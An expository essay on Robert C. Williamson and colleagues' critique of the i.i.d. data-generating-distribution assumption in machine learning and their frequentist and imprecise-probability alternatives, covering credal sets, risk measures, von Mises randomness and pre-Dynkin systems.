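# Robert C. Williamson's work on imprecise and frequentist foundations of probability

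## The standard probability model in machine learning and Williamson's objections to it

Robert C. Williamson is professor of foundations of machine learning systems at the University of Tübingen. According to his homepage, he moved there in 2021 after three decades at the Australian National University. With Christian Fröhlich, Rabanus Derr and Benedikt Höltgen, he has since asked whether ordinary probability theory is the right foundation for machine learning, in which computers learn to make predictions from examples. The group draws on two older traditions that few machine learning researchers use: Richard von Mises's theory of probability as long-run frequency, and imprecise probability, which describes uncertainty by a set of probabilities, or by lower and upper bounds, instead of a single number.

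### The standard model and the case for it

A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan has records of past borrowers' attributes (income, age, existing debts) and whether each borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches a class of possible rules for one that fits these records. The bank then applies the rule to new applicants, and a theory of learning has to explain why the rule should work for them.

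Explanations of the standard model usually start from the axioms that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. A probability $P$ assigns every event a number between 0 and 1, assigns 1 to the certain event, and adds up over mutually exclusive events. Machine learning adds the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption that each data point, a pair $(x,y)$ of attributes and outcome, comes independently from one fixed distribution $P$, which researchers call the true or data-generating distribution. The obvious way to judge a prediction rule $f$ is then by its average loss $E_P[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction.

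By the law of large numbers, the average loss of a fixed rule on the data approaches its average loss under $P$ as data accumulate. That alone would not help the bank, because the algorithm picks its rule after seeing the data, and among enough rules one will fit by luck. Vladimir Vapnik's statistical learning theory deals with this. Take $l$ training examples and a class of rules with VC dimension $h$ (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way). The probability that any rule in the class has an error rate under $P$ more than $\epsilon$ away from its error rate on the training data is below

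$$9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\,e^{-\epsilon^2 l/4}.$$

For straight-line boundaries in a plane, $h=3$. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the bound is above 1 at 10,000 examples, which makes it useless, and roughly 2 in 100 million at 20,000. The bound doesn't depend on what $P$ is, so the bank needs to know only that a distribution exists and that its data came from it.

This assumption is very useful, and accepting it doesn't require taking $P$ literally. A defender can call it an idealisation, like the frictionless plane, and can add a second distribution when the world changes between training and use ("distribution shift"). In *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, Derr and Williamson (2025) think the assumption is inadequate but acknowledge that it delivers the convergence results behind these guarantees. The assumption also gives every learner the same target, because the true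 conditional probability $P(Y|X)$, if it exists, is the best probability forecast for any purpose.

### Finite populations in place of a true distribution

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, argue that no such $P$ exists, and that for data about people it is often harmful to pretend otherwise. Quantum mechanics would not supply it, they argue, because even if physics is indeterministic, the quantum probability of heads for the same coin could be above 50 per cent on one toss and below it on another, depending on tiny differences in conditions. That probability would have little to do with the 50 per cent that everyone uses. The 50 per cent figure looks objective because further information hardly ever changes it, which is also why casinos can make money from roulette.

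A more promising defence identifies $P$ with frequencies in a whole population, such as everyone in the UK over 10 or 20 years. That distribution exists, but it is a poor target for a model. The more attributes the data include, the fewer people share each profile, and a profile's frequency can change a lot depending on whether the window is 10 years or 20. In Höltgen and Williamson's credit example, three people among millions share a very favourable profile and two of them happen to default, so the "true" probability of default for that profile is 2/3. A lender wants a model to capture the general pattern that people with high incomes tend to repay, not to reproduce that number. The i.i.d. assumption also treats the data as if the same case could come up repeatedly, but a bank's past loans do not return as future ones.

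If there is no $P$, the success of learning needs another explanation, and Höltgen and Williamson give one by adapting Vapnik's proof. They consider a finite population of $l+k$ data points and draw $l$ of them without replacement as the training set. Provided $k \ge l > 2/\epsilon$, the proportion of possible training sets for which some rule's error on the remaining $k$ points differs from its training error by more than $\epsilon$ is less than the same expression as above. The proof uses an imaginary test set of $l$ points drawn from the remaining $k$. Whenever a rule's training error is off by more than $\epsilon$, its error on at least half of the possible test sets differs from its training error by more than $\epsilon/2$, so it is enough to count the ways of splitting $2l$ points into two halves on which a rule's errors differ by that much. As $k$ goes to infinity, the result becomes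 Vapnik's original theorem.

So the group keeps almost all of classical learning theory here. But the new theorem is about proportions of possible training sets, and a bank has only one training set. To conclude that its records are probably representative, the bank must assume something about how they were produced, for instance that every possible training set was equally likely, and this reintroduces probability. A defender of the standard model could fairly say that the argument still needs a probability assumption, only at a different step. But the assumption now concerns who got into the data, which people can investigate.

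Höltgen and Williamson borrow a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng for this. Let $N$ be the size of the population, $l$ the size of the sample, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the model's errors in the population, and $\rho$ the correlation between a person's error and whether that person is in the sample. Then

$$\text{mean error in sample} - \text{mean error in population} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{N-l}{l}}\;\sigma.$$

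With a population of 100 million and a sample of 100,000, the square root is about 32. A correlation of 0.01 then shifts the sample mean by about a third of a standard deviation, which is the typical error of a random sample of ten people. In his talk *The Rhetoric of Machine Learning*, Williamson (2024) cited a similar case, a Facebook survey on vaccine hesitancy with 250,000 respondents that was about as informative as a random sample of size 10. He called "drawn iid" an incantation that spares researchers from asking where their data came from.

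The 2026 revision of the finite-population paper, retitled *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, focuses on the practical effects of treating such distributions as real. Austria's public employment service defended a model for allocating job training by saying that its predictions followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". If there are no real chances of this kind, the service has to defend its choice of attributes, time frame and loss function instead. Höltgen and Williamson also point to findings on credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis, where models with nearly the same, near-optimal average loss gave predictions for the same individual that differed by 20 to 40 percentage points. The standard view implies that at most one of those models can be right about that person, whereas Höltgen and Williamson hold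 that there is no true individual probability for any of them to match.

The disagreement between models does not settle who is correct, since a believer in $P$ can attribute it to small samples and restricted model classes. Their own experiment does not settle it either. Models trained to predict income from 2014 data for the four largest US states did worse on each subsequent year, but a believer can call this distribution shift. They reply that when each conditional probability rests on two or three people, the shift can be almost arbitrary, so calling it distribution shift explains little. This reply is strong for detailed profiles but much weaker for coarse ones. They still accept the standard model for gambling devices and random number generators, and think many languages may be stable enough for it too.

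In *The rhetoric of machine learning*, Williamson (2026) extends this criticism to the whole field. He argues that machine learning is a form of persuasion and so cannot be a neutral way to build models of the world.

### Randomness relative to a choice of tests

The independence part of the i.i.d. assumption raises a separate problem. In Kolmogorov's theory, two events $A$ and $B$ are independent if $P(A\cap B)=P(A)P(B)$. Derr and Williamson use a die to show that the same two events can be dependent under one $P$ and independent under another. Let $A$ be "one or two" and $B$ be "two or three". With a fair die, $P(A\cap B)=1/6$ while $P(A)P(B)=1/9$, so the events are dependent. If the die is loaded to show only twos and threes, equally often, both sides equal $1/2$ and the events are independent. The definition therefore has no real-world meaning until someone specifies what $P$ means, which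 Kolmogorov deliberately left open.

Von Mises, who axiomatised probability some 15 years before Kolmogorov, started from data. His basic object is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, standing for, say, "no rain" and "rain" on successive days, that meets two conditions. First, the relative frequency of ones (their share among the first $n$ entries) must converge to a limit, which is the probability. Second, the limit must be the same in every subsequence that a selection rule picks out, such as "every Sunday" or "every tenth day", so a gambler gains nothing by betting only on the selected days.

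The set of selection rules has to be restricted. If every rule were allowed, one would select exactly the days on which it rained, and the frequency of rain in that subsequence would be 1. Only trivial sequences, such as endless zeros, keep the same frequency under every rule. Whether a sequence is random therefore depends on which rules are chosen. Mathematicians have mostly settled on rules that a computer could carry out. Derr and Williamson see no reason why computability should be the right standard for modelling data, and want the choice to depend on the problem.

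Their example is a colony of penguins, some of which have flu. In von Mises's sense, flu is random with respect to sex if the share of sick penguins is the same among the females as in the whole colony. The i.i.d. assumption instead gives each penguin its own random variable and makes these variables independent of one another, without reference to sex or any other attribute.

The penguin example also leads Derr and Williamson to claim that randomness and fairness are the same thing. A common criterion of fairness in machine learning requires predictions to be independent of membership in sensitive groups, so that a bank approves the same share of women as of applicants overall. If the selection rule is membership in a group, predictions are fair to that group exactly when they are random with respect to it. Derr and Williamson conclude that choosing a notion of randomness is an ethical choice,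 as contestable as the choice of groups to protect. The proof is immediate because they define both randomness and fairness as the same kind of independence, and they grant that the equivalence depends on a very reduced idea of fairness. Even so, data that were random with respect to every possible group would be constant and therefore useless, so a bank could not hope to collect "perfectly fair" data.

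This objection leaves most of the standard theory's mathematics intact. Derr and Williamson prove that von Mises's condition and Kolmogorov's product formula agree for selection rules whose own frequency converges to a positive limit, once the formula is generalised to probabilities that need only be finitely additive. They give up the idea that one notion of randomness suits every problem. Von Mises's theory does not guarantee a probability for the intersection of two events that each have one, and it still requires frequencies to converge. The group has pursued both points further. The theory's use of infinite sequences is in some tension with the finite-population argument, in which Höltgen and Williamson want to discuss only data that somebody could in principle observe. Derr and Williamson call the infinite sequence an openly stated idealisation and leave approximate randomness, the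 kind a practitioner could check, to future work.

### The average as one choice among many

Suppose one credit model gives every customer a loss of 1, while another gives nine in ten customers no loss and the tenth a loss of 10. Both average 1, so the standard theory ranks them equally. In *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2022) treat averaging as just one attitude to risk, the neutral one, and study alternatives. A well-known alternative is conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst share of losses. Over the worst tenth, it is 1 for the first model and 10 for the second. It is one of the spectral risk measures, a family that ranges from the plain average to the worst case.

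Their other motive is ambiguity, where nobody can say what the probabilities are. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays \$100. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability fits these preferences, because indifference between colours implies that each colour in the second urn is 50 per cent likely, which should make the urns equally attractive. Fröhlich and Williamson regard the preference for the first urn as rationally permissible. They argue that anyone who calls the preference a mistake and asks people to correct it must justify classical probability without already assuming that theory.

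They use credal sets and lower and upper probabilities for both problems. If a forecast puts the chance of rain tomorrow between 20 and 30 per cent, the credal set is the set of probability distributions that the forecast allows, here those with a chance of rain $p$ from 0.2 to 0.3. The lower probability of rain is the smallest value of $p$, 0.2, and the upper probability is the largest, 0.3. For a dry day, the lower and upper probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8.

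Suppose an organiser plans an outdoor concert that will lose €10,000 if it rains and €1,000 if it stays dry. In thousands of euros, the expected loss is $10p+(1-p)=1+9p$, which ranges from 2.8 to 3.7 over the credal set. The largest value, 3.7, is the upper expectation. If holding the concert in a hall would definitely lose €3,000, an organiser who goes by the upper expectation books the hall, while one with a precise forecast of 20 per cent stays outdoors.

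Writing $\overline{E}(X)$ for the upper expectation of an uncertain loss $X$, three axioms characterise it:

1. $\overline{E}(X)\le \sup X$. It never exceeds the largest possible loss.
2. $\overline{E}(\lambda X)=\lambda\overline{E}(X)$ for $\lambda>0$. Doubling every loss doubles it.
3. $\overline{E}(X+Y)\le\overline{E}(X)+\overline{E}(Y)$. Combining two losses never makes things worse than counting them separately.

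The ordinary average satisfies the third with equality, but for the rain forecast the inequality can be strict. Let $X$ be a loss of 1 if it rains and $Y$ a loss of 1 if it stays dry. Their sum is always 1, but their upper expectations are 0.3 and 0.8, which add up to 1.1, because a different member of the credal set is the worst case for each.

An assignment that obeys the axioms is coherent, meaning that it is the upper bound of the expectations over some set of ordinary probabilities. A forecaster who gave a lower probability of 20 per cent for rain and an upper probability of 70 per cent for a dry day would be incoherent, since the second number implies that the chance of rain is at least 30 per cent. Specialists in imprecise probability call $\overline{E}$ a coherent upper prevision, and in finance the same object is called a coherent risk measure. Fröhlich and Williamson build their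 work on this equivalence.

In machine learning, one can replace the average loss with the upper expectation $\overline{E}$ and look for the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Engineers already do this and call it distributional robustness, usually with a credal set that contains all distributions within some distance of the observed data. Fröhlich and Williamson call this "hallucinated ambiguity", because the engineer starts with one distribution and adds the others out of distrust of it.

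Of the three objections, this one keeps the most of the standard model. A credal set with a single member reduces to the ordinary average, and conditional value at risk still needs one underlying distribution of losses. Accepting the objection also means choosing a risk measure, because the axioms do not single one out. Fröhlich and Williamson find that an "objective" rule for combining several would not help, since there are about as many legitimate combination rules as risk measures.

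### Betting rates or frequencies

The 20 and 30 per cent still need an interpretation. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book made imprecise probability a field, read them as betting rates. He built on the work of the Bayesian Bruno de Finetti, who thought that each person should have a single fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, and should be willing to buy or sell at that price. Walley's forecaster buys at up to 20 cents, sells at 30 cents or more, and may do neither at prices in between. This seems sensible when there is little evidence. Fröhlich and Williamson repeat a philosopher's example, in which it is hard to see what precise rate anyone should offer on a bet that 24 men in Bulgaria are standing on their heads right now.

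The axioms make sense as rules for such a bettor. Suppose the bettor will take on the uncertain loss $X$ for a payment of $a$, and $Y$ for $b$. If the stakes are small enough that the values of the payments and losses simply add up, the bettor should take on both for $a+b$, which is the third axiom.

Williamson's group wants the same numbers to describe data rather than a person's willingness to bet. In *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2024) derive upper probabilities from relative frequencies that never settle, so "20 to 30 per cent" could describe a weather record in which the share of rainy days keeps drifting between those two values. Fröhlich (2025), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Machine Learning*, the dissertation he wrote under Williamson, covers risk measures and this frequency reading in separate parts, and observes that the meaning chosen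 for the numbers shapes the resulting mathematics. The betting and frequency readings differ on Ellsberg's second urn. A bettor who does not know what is in it has good reason to quote an interval. But if someone kept drawing balls at random and putting them back, the share of red would settle on a single number, so the probability of red is precise on the frequency reading.

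## Must relative frequencies settle down?

On the frequency reading, an event has an imprecise probability only if its relative frequency fails to converge. The first of von Mises's two conditions, the stability axiom, excludes that possibility. Take a sequence of outcomes $\omega_1,\omega_2,\ldots$ and let $1_A(\omega_i)$ be 1 if event $A$ occurs at observation $i$, and 0 if it does not. The axiom requires this limit to exist:

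$$P(A)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}1_A(\omega_i).$$

For the second condition, the randomness axiom, let $S(i)=1$ when a selection rule picks observation $i$, and $S(i)=0$ when it does not. Then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}1_A(\omega_i)\,S(i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(i)}=P(A)$$

for every rule $S$ in some set fixed in advance. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … satisfies the stability axiom, with a limit of 1/2, but violates the randomness axiom if the set includes the rule "every second observation".

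In *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, Fröhlich and colleagues start from the sequence itself, as von Mises did, and ask what remains of probability without his stability axiom.

### Convergence as an assumption

No finite amount of data can show that a frequency converges. A frequency that has stayed near 50 per cent for a million coin tosses may still drift away over the next ten million. Fröhlich and colleagues therefore treat convergence as an idealisation of data that look stable, and propose divergence as the matching idealisation of data whose frequencies keep changing. Finite data cannot show divergence either, so the choice between the two has to depend on which is more useful for the data at hand.

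Many statisticians would answer that convergence is a theorem. By the strong law of large numbers, if $X_1,X_2,\ldots$ are i.i.d. with a finite expectation $E$, their running average $\bar X_n$ satisfies

$$P\left(\lim_{n\to\infty}\bar X_n=E\right)=1.$$

But the average does not converge for some sequences, and the theorem shows only that these sequences have probability zero under $P$. To conclude that they will not occur in practice, one must already know what probability zero means for actual data, which is what the theorem was supposed to explain.

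Other ways of measuring how rare the exceptions are can give the opposite answer. In one standard topological sense, the convergent sequences are rare, and in a typical sequence of zeros and ones the frequency of ones keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0 and arbitrarily close to 1. A different topology reverses the answer again. Fröhlich and colleagues list six such results and conclude that none of them shows how common unstable data are in the world. I.i.d. data still have convergent frequencies, but the theorem gives no reason to think a particular data set is i.i.d.

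### What Gorban measured

Fröhlich and colleagues' evidence that unstable data exist comes from a 2017 book by Igor Gorban of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences. His earlier paper *Phenomenon of Statistical Stability* (2014) describes similar measurements, including a city's mains voltage over 60 hours, the Earth's magnetic field near Moscow over 13 years, waves in the Black Sea, air temperature and rainfall in Moscow and Kyiv, and the brightness of two X-ray sources. Gorban computed the running average of each series and divided its variance over the record by the variance of the measurements themselves. In a stable series this ratio shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

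Gorban found that statistical forecasts of the waves were practically impossible beyond 10 to 12 hours, and forecasts of the magnetic field beyond a few years. Air temperature became noticeably unstable after a few weeks. But rainfall stayed practically stable for many decades, and one of the X-ray sources kept a stable average for all 13 years of observation. Gorban still hypothesized that all real physical quantities are unstable, except perhaps constants such as the speed of light, but added that the instability is significant only over long observation intervals.

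This is weaker support than the theory needs. The series are averages of physical quantities, not relative frequencies of events, so they bear more directly on upper expectations than on upper probabilities. None of them records individual outcomes such as loan defaults, and the rainfall data do not support the claim that the share of rainy days drifts for ever between 20 and 30 per cent. An average that drifts throughout a finite record may also converge later. A slow regular cycle, for example, causes drift in any record shorter than the cycle, but its average eventually settles.

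A course of lectures, *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)* (2014), reports another search for experimental data that violate statistical stability, which found none. Specialists in imprecise probability discussed Gorban's books on their mailing list. Erik Quaeghebeur thought that Gorban's results could justify imprecise models even where data are plentiful, but that Gorban had worked in relative isolation, and Gert De Cooman (2018) agreed.

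Social data may be a better place to look for unstable frequencies. Victor Ivanenko and Valery Labkovsky argued in 1993 that stable frequencies break down once people act deliberately. In machine learning, people respond to predictions about them and so change the data on which the next model will train. This is a plausible reason to expect drift, but it is not a measurement of it.

### From a sequence to a credal set

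A simple example of a frequency that never settles is a sequence built from blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, alternately all ones and all zeros:

$$1,\;00,\;1111,\;00000000,\;\ldots$$

The frequency of ones is 1/3 after 3 terms, 5/7 after 7, 1/3 again after 15, and 21/31 (about 0.68) after 31. Each block is one term longer than everything before it put together, so it can always pull the frequency back. The frequency swings for ever between values that approach 1/3 and 2/3. (Fröhlich and colleagues give the same range for a similar sequence in which every block length occurs twice, 0, 1, 00, 11, 0000, 1111 and so on, but there the frequency of ones swings only between 1/3 and 1/2.)

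After $n$ observations, the relative frequencies form an ordinary probability distribution $P_n$, the empirical distribution. The sequence $P_1,P_2,\ldots$ may not converge, but it always has at least one cluster point, because the space of all distributions is compact and so some subsequence converges. The set of all cluster points is the credal set. In the block example, the credal set contains every distribution that gives a one a probability from 1/3 to 2/3, because the frequency keeps swinging between these values in ever smaller steps and so passes close to every value in between.

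The upper probability of an event, and the upper expectation of a loss $X$, then have simple formulas:

$$\overline{P}(A)=\limsup_{n\to\infty}P_n(A),\qquad \overline{E}(X)=\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X(\omega_i).$$

The limit superior of a sequence of numbers is its largest cluster point, so a one has an upper probability of 2/3. Its lower probability is the smallest cluster point, 1/3. These bounds are coherent because they come from a set of ordinary probabilities.

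Every sequence gets a credal set in this way, which answers a standard objection to frequentism, that probability is undefined when relative frequencies have no limit. If all the frequencies converge, the credal set has one member, which is von Mises's probability.

The construction comes from Ivanenko, who called the credal set the "statistical regularity" of the data. *On regularities of mass random phenomena* (2012) proves in the same framework that every mass phenomenon has such a regularity, which is a single probability in the ordinary random case. Fröhlich and colleagues connected the construction to Walley's theory and gave their own argument for using the largest cluster point to value a loss.

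Suppose the concert organiser from the earlier example puts on an outdoor concert every day, losing €10,000 if it rains and €1,000 if it stays dry, and rainy days follow the block sequence. The average daily loss swings between about €4,000 and €7,000. If an insurer took over these losses for €6,500 a day, its average net loss would repeatedly climb back to about €500 a day. The smallest fee that prevents such recurring losses is €7,000, the upper expectation. This assumes that the insurer cares only about long-run averages and wants protection at every late stage. An insurer who planned to stop on a known date would have less reason to charge for the highest average loss.

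### Conditional frequencies and the generalized Bayes rule

To find the probability of $A$ given $B$, a frequentist looks only at the observations in which $B$ occurred and counts how many of them also belong to $A$. After $n$ observations this share is

$$P_n(A\mid B)=\frac{P_n(A\cap B)}{P_n(B)}.$$

The numerator and denominator of the conditional frequency come from the same empirical distribution $P_n$. So if the lower probability of $B$ is positive, the conditional frequency is close to $P(A\cap B)/P(B)$ whenever $P_n$ is close to a member $P$ of the credal set. The cluster points of the conditional frequencies are therefore the values obtained by conditioning each member of the credal set separately, as in the generalized Bayes rule.

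Suppose there are three outcomes, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and their relative frequencies move back and forth in a straight line between $(0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$ and $(0.1, 0.4, 0.5)$. The probability of $a$ given "$a$ or $b$" is $0.2/0.4=0.5$ under the first distribution and $0.1/0.5=0.2$ under the second. The distributions between them give values between 0.2 and 0.5, so the upper conditional probability is 0.5. Dividing the upper probability of $a$, 0.2, by the upper probability of "$a$ or $b$", 0.5, gives 0.4, which is too low because the two upper probabilities come from different distributions.

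Walley had reached the same rule from betting. In his version, the upper expectation of $X$ given $B$ is the payment $\alpha$ that solves $\overline{E}(1_B(X-\alpha))=0$, which makes a bet that is called off unless $B$ occurs just acceptable. The two versions agree because the average of $1_B(X-\alpha)$ over all observations equals the average of $X-\alpha$ over the observations with $B$, multiplied by the frequency of $B$. That frequency eventually stays above some positive number, so the limit superior of one average is at most zero exactly when the other's is.

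The best argument for the frequency reading is probably that the updating rule follows from counting and doesn't have to be added as a further principle. The counting definition works even when $B$ has a limiting frequency of zero, where Kolmogorov's theory leaves the conditional probability arbitrary. If $B$ occurs only once in the whole sequence, and $A$ occurs with it, the probability of $A$ given $B$ is 1. Fröhlich and colleagues count this as an advantage, although a probability based on a single case is a poor guide to other cases.

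### From a credal set back to a sequence

By the converse theorem, if there are finitely many possible outcomes, every coherent upper expectation comes from some sequence. Such a sequence is easy to construct when there are two outcomes. For the probability of rain to range from 0.2 to 0.3, we can add rainy days until their share reaches 0.3, then add dry days until that share falls to 0.2, and repeat.

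With three outcomes, the relative frequencies can be represented as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for "all $a$", "all $b$" and "all $c$". Observation $n+1$ moves the point towards one of the corners, by a distance of at most about $1/n$. Adding outcomes in suitable proportions can move the point in any direction, and so around any closed curve of finite length. The proof approximates the curve by a polygon, moves the point around it, and then repeats the circuit with finer and finer polygons. The errors shrink to zero, and the cluster points are exactly the points of the curve.

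A coherent upper expectation corresponds to a convex set of distributions in the triangle. The largest expected loss over this set occurs on its boundary, so it is enough to trace the boundary. With more than three outcomes, the boundary is not a curve, so the proof uses curves through finitely many points that approximate the set more and more closely. In one demonstration, two trips around a small figure of eight took 85,677 observations.

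Ivanenko had a similar theorem, but it used "sampling nets", in which each moment can bring a new batch of observations that replaces the earlier ones. Peter Walley and Terrence Fine (1982) had a version for sequences that covered only upper probabilities, which carry less information than upper expectations. The conference version, *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2023), credits Williamson with most of the proof of the converse theorem and with the idea of comparing Ivanenko and Walley. Fröhlich did most of the rest and most of the writing, and Derr contributed discussions, suggestions and some of the text.

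Fröhlich and colleagues conclude that anyone who holds a credal set as a state of belief can also be understood as reasoning about a sequence. The theorem establishes this, but it does not make such sequences likely, and the rain example suggests that they would be strange. If the share of rainy days stood at 30 per cent after 100 years, it would take 50 years without any rain to bring it down to 20 per cent, or longer if some rain fell. Later dry spells would have to be longer still. A frequency can swing for ever only if the causes of the swings operate on ever longer timescales.

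### Changing probabilities

A defender of the standard theory could describe the block sequence without a credal set by giving each day its own precise probability of rain, 1 during the blocks of ones and 0 during the blocks of zeros. This is consistent with the law of large numbers because, as Gorban points out, Chebyshev's version says that the average of independent observations approaches the average of their expectations, but neither average has to converge.

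Fröhlich and colleagues reply that this raises the question of what the changing "probabilities" mean. Each day occurs only once, so its probability is not a frequency of anything. They make a similar complaint about Walley and Fine, who gave each individual trial an imprecise probability and interpreted it as a propensity, a tendency of the set-up to produce certain outcomes. The reply works against someone who defines probability as long-run frequency, but it is much weaker against someone who treats the daily probabilities as parts of a model and judges the model by its predictions.

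A 1970 result by Fine strengthens the defender's position. He showed that finite sequences which no short computer program can generate have frequencies that appear to converge, and that sequences with diverging frequencies have low complexity. Persistently unstable data therefore contain some pattern that a better model might exploit. The block sequence is an extreme case, since a one-line rule predicts every term. Fröhlich and colleagues call Fine's findings surprising and leave the comparison with their own approach to future work.

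### Finite data and selection rules

The most serious objection is that no finite stretch of data has any bearing on a limit. Replacing the first million observations with any others would leave the credal set unchanged. Marco Cattaneo, who studied trials whose probabilities nature picks from an interval, concluded in 2017 that imprecise probabilities "do not have a generally valid, clear empirical meaning". Von Mises's theory faces the same problem, but it also has the randomness axiom, which Fröhlich and colleagues compare to the i.i.d. assumption because both allow conclusions about new data from a finite sample. Their own theory has no comparable axiom. They concede that it needs selection rules before it has empirical content, and call the paper a first step.

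One way to bring the selection rules back is to require the same instability in every subsequence they select. Adrian Papamarcou and Fine proved in 1991 that for any credal set over finitely many outcomes, and any countable set of selection rules, some sequence has the same upper probabilities in every selected subsequence. Alternatively, the frequencies could converge within each subsequence, but to different limits. De Cooman and Jasper De Bock instead define randomness through betting. They call a sequence random for an interval of probabilities if no permitted strategy can win unlimited money from a bookmaker who quotes that interval. De Cooman described precise randomness as "a very small island in a sea of interesting phenomena". Fröhlich and colleagues expect connections with this work but found the technical differences hard to bridge.

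The follow-up paper, *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024), studies how unstable totals relate to differences between subsequences. In its basic model, the observations are independent, and each has its own precise distribution $p_i$ from a credal set. The earlier paper had criticised this kind of changing probability, but Fröhlich and Williamson adopt it here as a modelling assumption. They later use such models to build others in which even a single observation has an imprecise probability.

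Two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one with probability 0.8, illustrate the difference between the two effects. If someone alternates them, the overall frequency of heads converges to 0.5, which doesn't reveal that there are two coins. Selecting every second toss does, because it picks out a single coin. If someone instead uses the coins in alternating blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the overall frequency swings for ever between 0.4 and 0.6, which is still a narrower range than that of the underlying probabilities.

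Earlier frequentists had mostly studied one effect or the other. Walley and Fine (1982) and Ivanenko concentrated on unstable totals, while Fine's later group looked for hidden differences and compared selection rules to microscope lenses, with more complex rules revealing more of the credal set. The hidden differences are probably more important for machine learning, because they do not depend on frequencies that drift forever and they correspond to the familiar problem of a model that fits a population on average but is wrong about some groups within it.

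The two effects also differ in how easy they are to estimate. For unstable totals, Fröhlich and Williamson report a negative result about an estimator that Walley and Fine had proposed, though they argue that the result does not warrant pessimism. The block sequence illustrates the difficulty, because the frequency of ones ranges from 1/3 to 1 over the first 31 terms, and an analyst who sees only those terms has to guess how many early values to ignore. Hidden groups require only ordinary counting within each group, but somebody has to propose the right groups first.

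## Must every event have a probability?

Even when the relative frequencies of two events converge, the relative frequency with which they occur together may not. Suppose that it rains on exactly one day of every pair (days 1 and 2, days 3 and 4, and so on). The share of rainy days converges to 1/2, as does the share of even-numbered days. Suppose also that the rain falls on the even day in the first pair, on the odd day in the next two pairs, on the even day in the next four, and so on in blocks that keep doubling. The share of days that are both even and rainy then swings forever between values near 1/6 and 1/3. "Even and rainy" therefore has no probability in von Mises's sense, although "even" and "rainy" each do.

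Kolmogorov's theory excludes this case by requiring the events that have probabilities to form an algebra. If $A$ and $B$ belong to an algebra, so do "not $A$", "$A$ or $B$" and "$A$ and $B$". In *Systems of Precision*, Derr and Williamson (2023) drop this requirement and work out what remains of probability theory. Their shorter conference paper, *The Set Structure of Precision* (2023), contains the main results. Kolmogorov himself wrote in 1929 that anyone who poses a probability problem should specify which events have probabilities.

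Long-run frequencies are one of several cases that motivate Derr and Williamson. Another is a learning algorithm that can't query all attributes together because of privacy rules, missing data or limits on database access. In quantum physics, a particle's position and momentum each have a probability distribution, but the two are incompatible and have no joint distribution. Decision theorists, who infer people's beliefs from their preferences between bets, face a similar problem. Someone who knows only how many balls in an urn are red or white, and how many are red or green, can quote exact odds on each of those events but not on red. In the urn and the database, a joint frequency exists and somebody could count it, but the frequency of days that are both even and rainy has no limit.

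### Pre-Dynkin systems

Derr and Williamson replace the algebra with a pre-Dynkin system, a collection $\mathcal D$ of events that meets three conditions:

1. $\mathcal D$ contains the empty set.
2. If $A$ is in $\mathcal D$, so is its complement.
3. If $A$ and $B$ are in $\mathcal D$ and cannot both occur, then $A\cup B$ is in $\mathcal D$.

These conditions match what one can calculate from probabilities already known. $P(A)$ determines the probability of "not $A$", and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, but no rule gives $P(A\cap B)$ from $P(A)$ and $P(B)$. Two events in $\mathcal D$ are compatible if their intersection is also in $\mathcal D$. An algebra is a pre-Dynkin system in which all events are compatible.

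The smallest pre-Dynkin system that is not an algebra has four outcomes, 1 to 4, and Derr and Williamson use it throughout with $P(\{1,2\})=0.5$ and $P(\{1,3\})=0.2$. Suppose one agency tells a bank that half of its applicants have a high income, another tells it that a fifth own a home, and privacy rules forbid linking the two files. Outcome 1 is an applicant with both attributes, 2 is one with only the high income, 3 is one with only the home, and 4 is one with neither. The events with precise probabilities are $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$, their complements, the empty set and the whole set. "High income" and "home owner" are incompatible because their intersection, $\{1\}$, is not in the system.

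The unknown $P(\{1\})$, which we call $t$, determines the other probabilities. Since no probability can be negative, $t$ must lie between 0 and 0.2.

| Event | Applicants | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{1\}$ | high income and home | $t$ | 0 to 0.2 |
| $\{2\}$ | high income, no home | $0.5-t$ | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| $\{3\}$ | home, no high income | $0.2-t$ | 0 to 0.2 |
| $\{4\}$ | neither | $0.3+t$ | 0.3 to 0.5 |
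| $\{1,4\}$ | both or neither | $0.3+2t$ | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| $\{3,4\}$ | no high income | $0.5$ | exactly 0.5 |
| $\{2,4\}$ | no home | $0.8$ | exactly 0.8 |

The credal set consists of the distributions with $t$ from 0 to 0.2, and the endpoints of the ranges are the lower and upper probabilities. A cruder method bounds an event's probability using the precise events it contains and those that contain it. For $\{1,4\}$ these are only the empty set and the whole set, so the bounds are 0 and 1. These bounds are incoherent, because the same method gives $\{1\}$ and $\{4\}$ upper bounds of 0.2 and 0.5, so the upper bound for $\{1,4\}$ should be at most 0.7. Derr and Williamson prove that the cruder bounds are never tighter than those from the credal set.

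The probability that a high-income applicant owns a home is $t/0.5$, which ranges from 0 to 0.4. The upper value equals the upper probability of $\{1\}$ divided by the probability of $\{1,2\}$. This shortcut failed for the drifting frequencies of the previous section, but it works here because every distribution in the credal set gives $\{1,2\}$ the same probability. The distributions differ only in how income and home ownership depend on each other.

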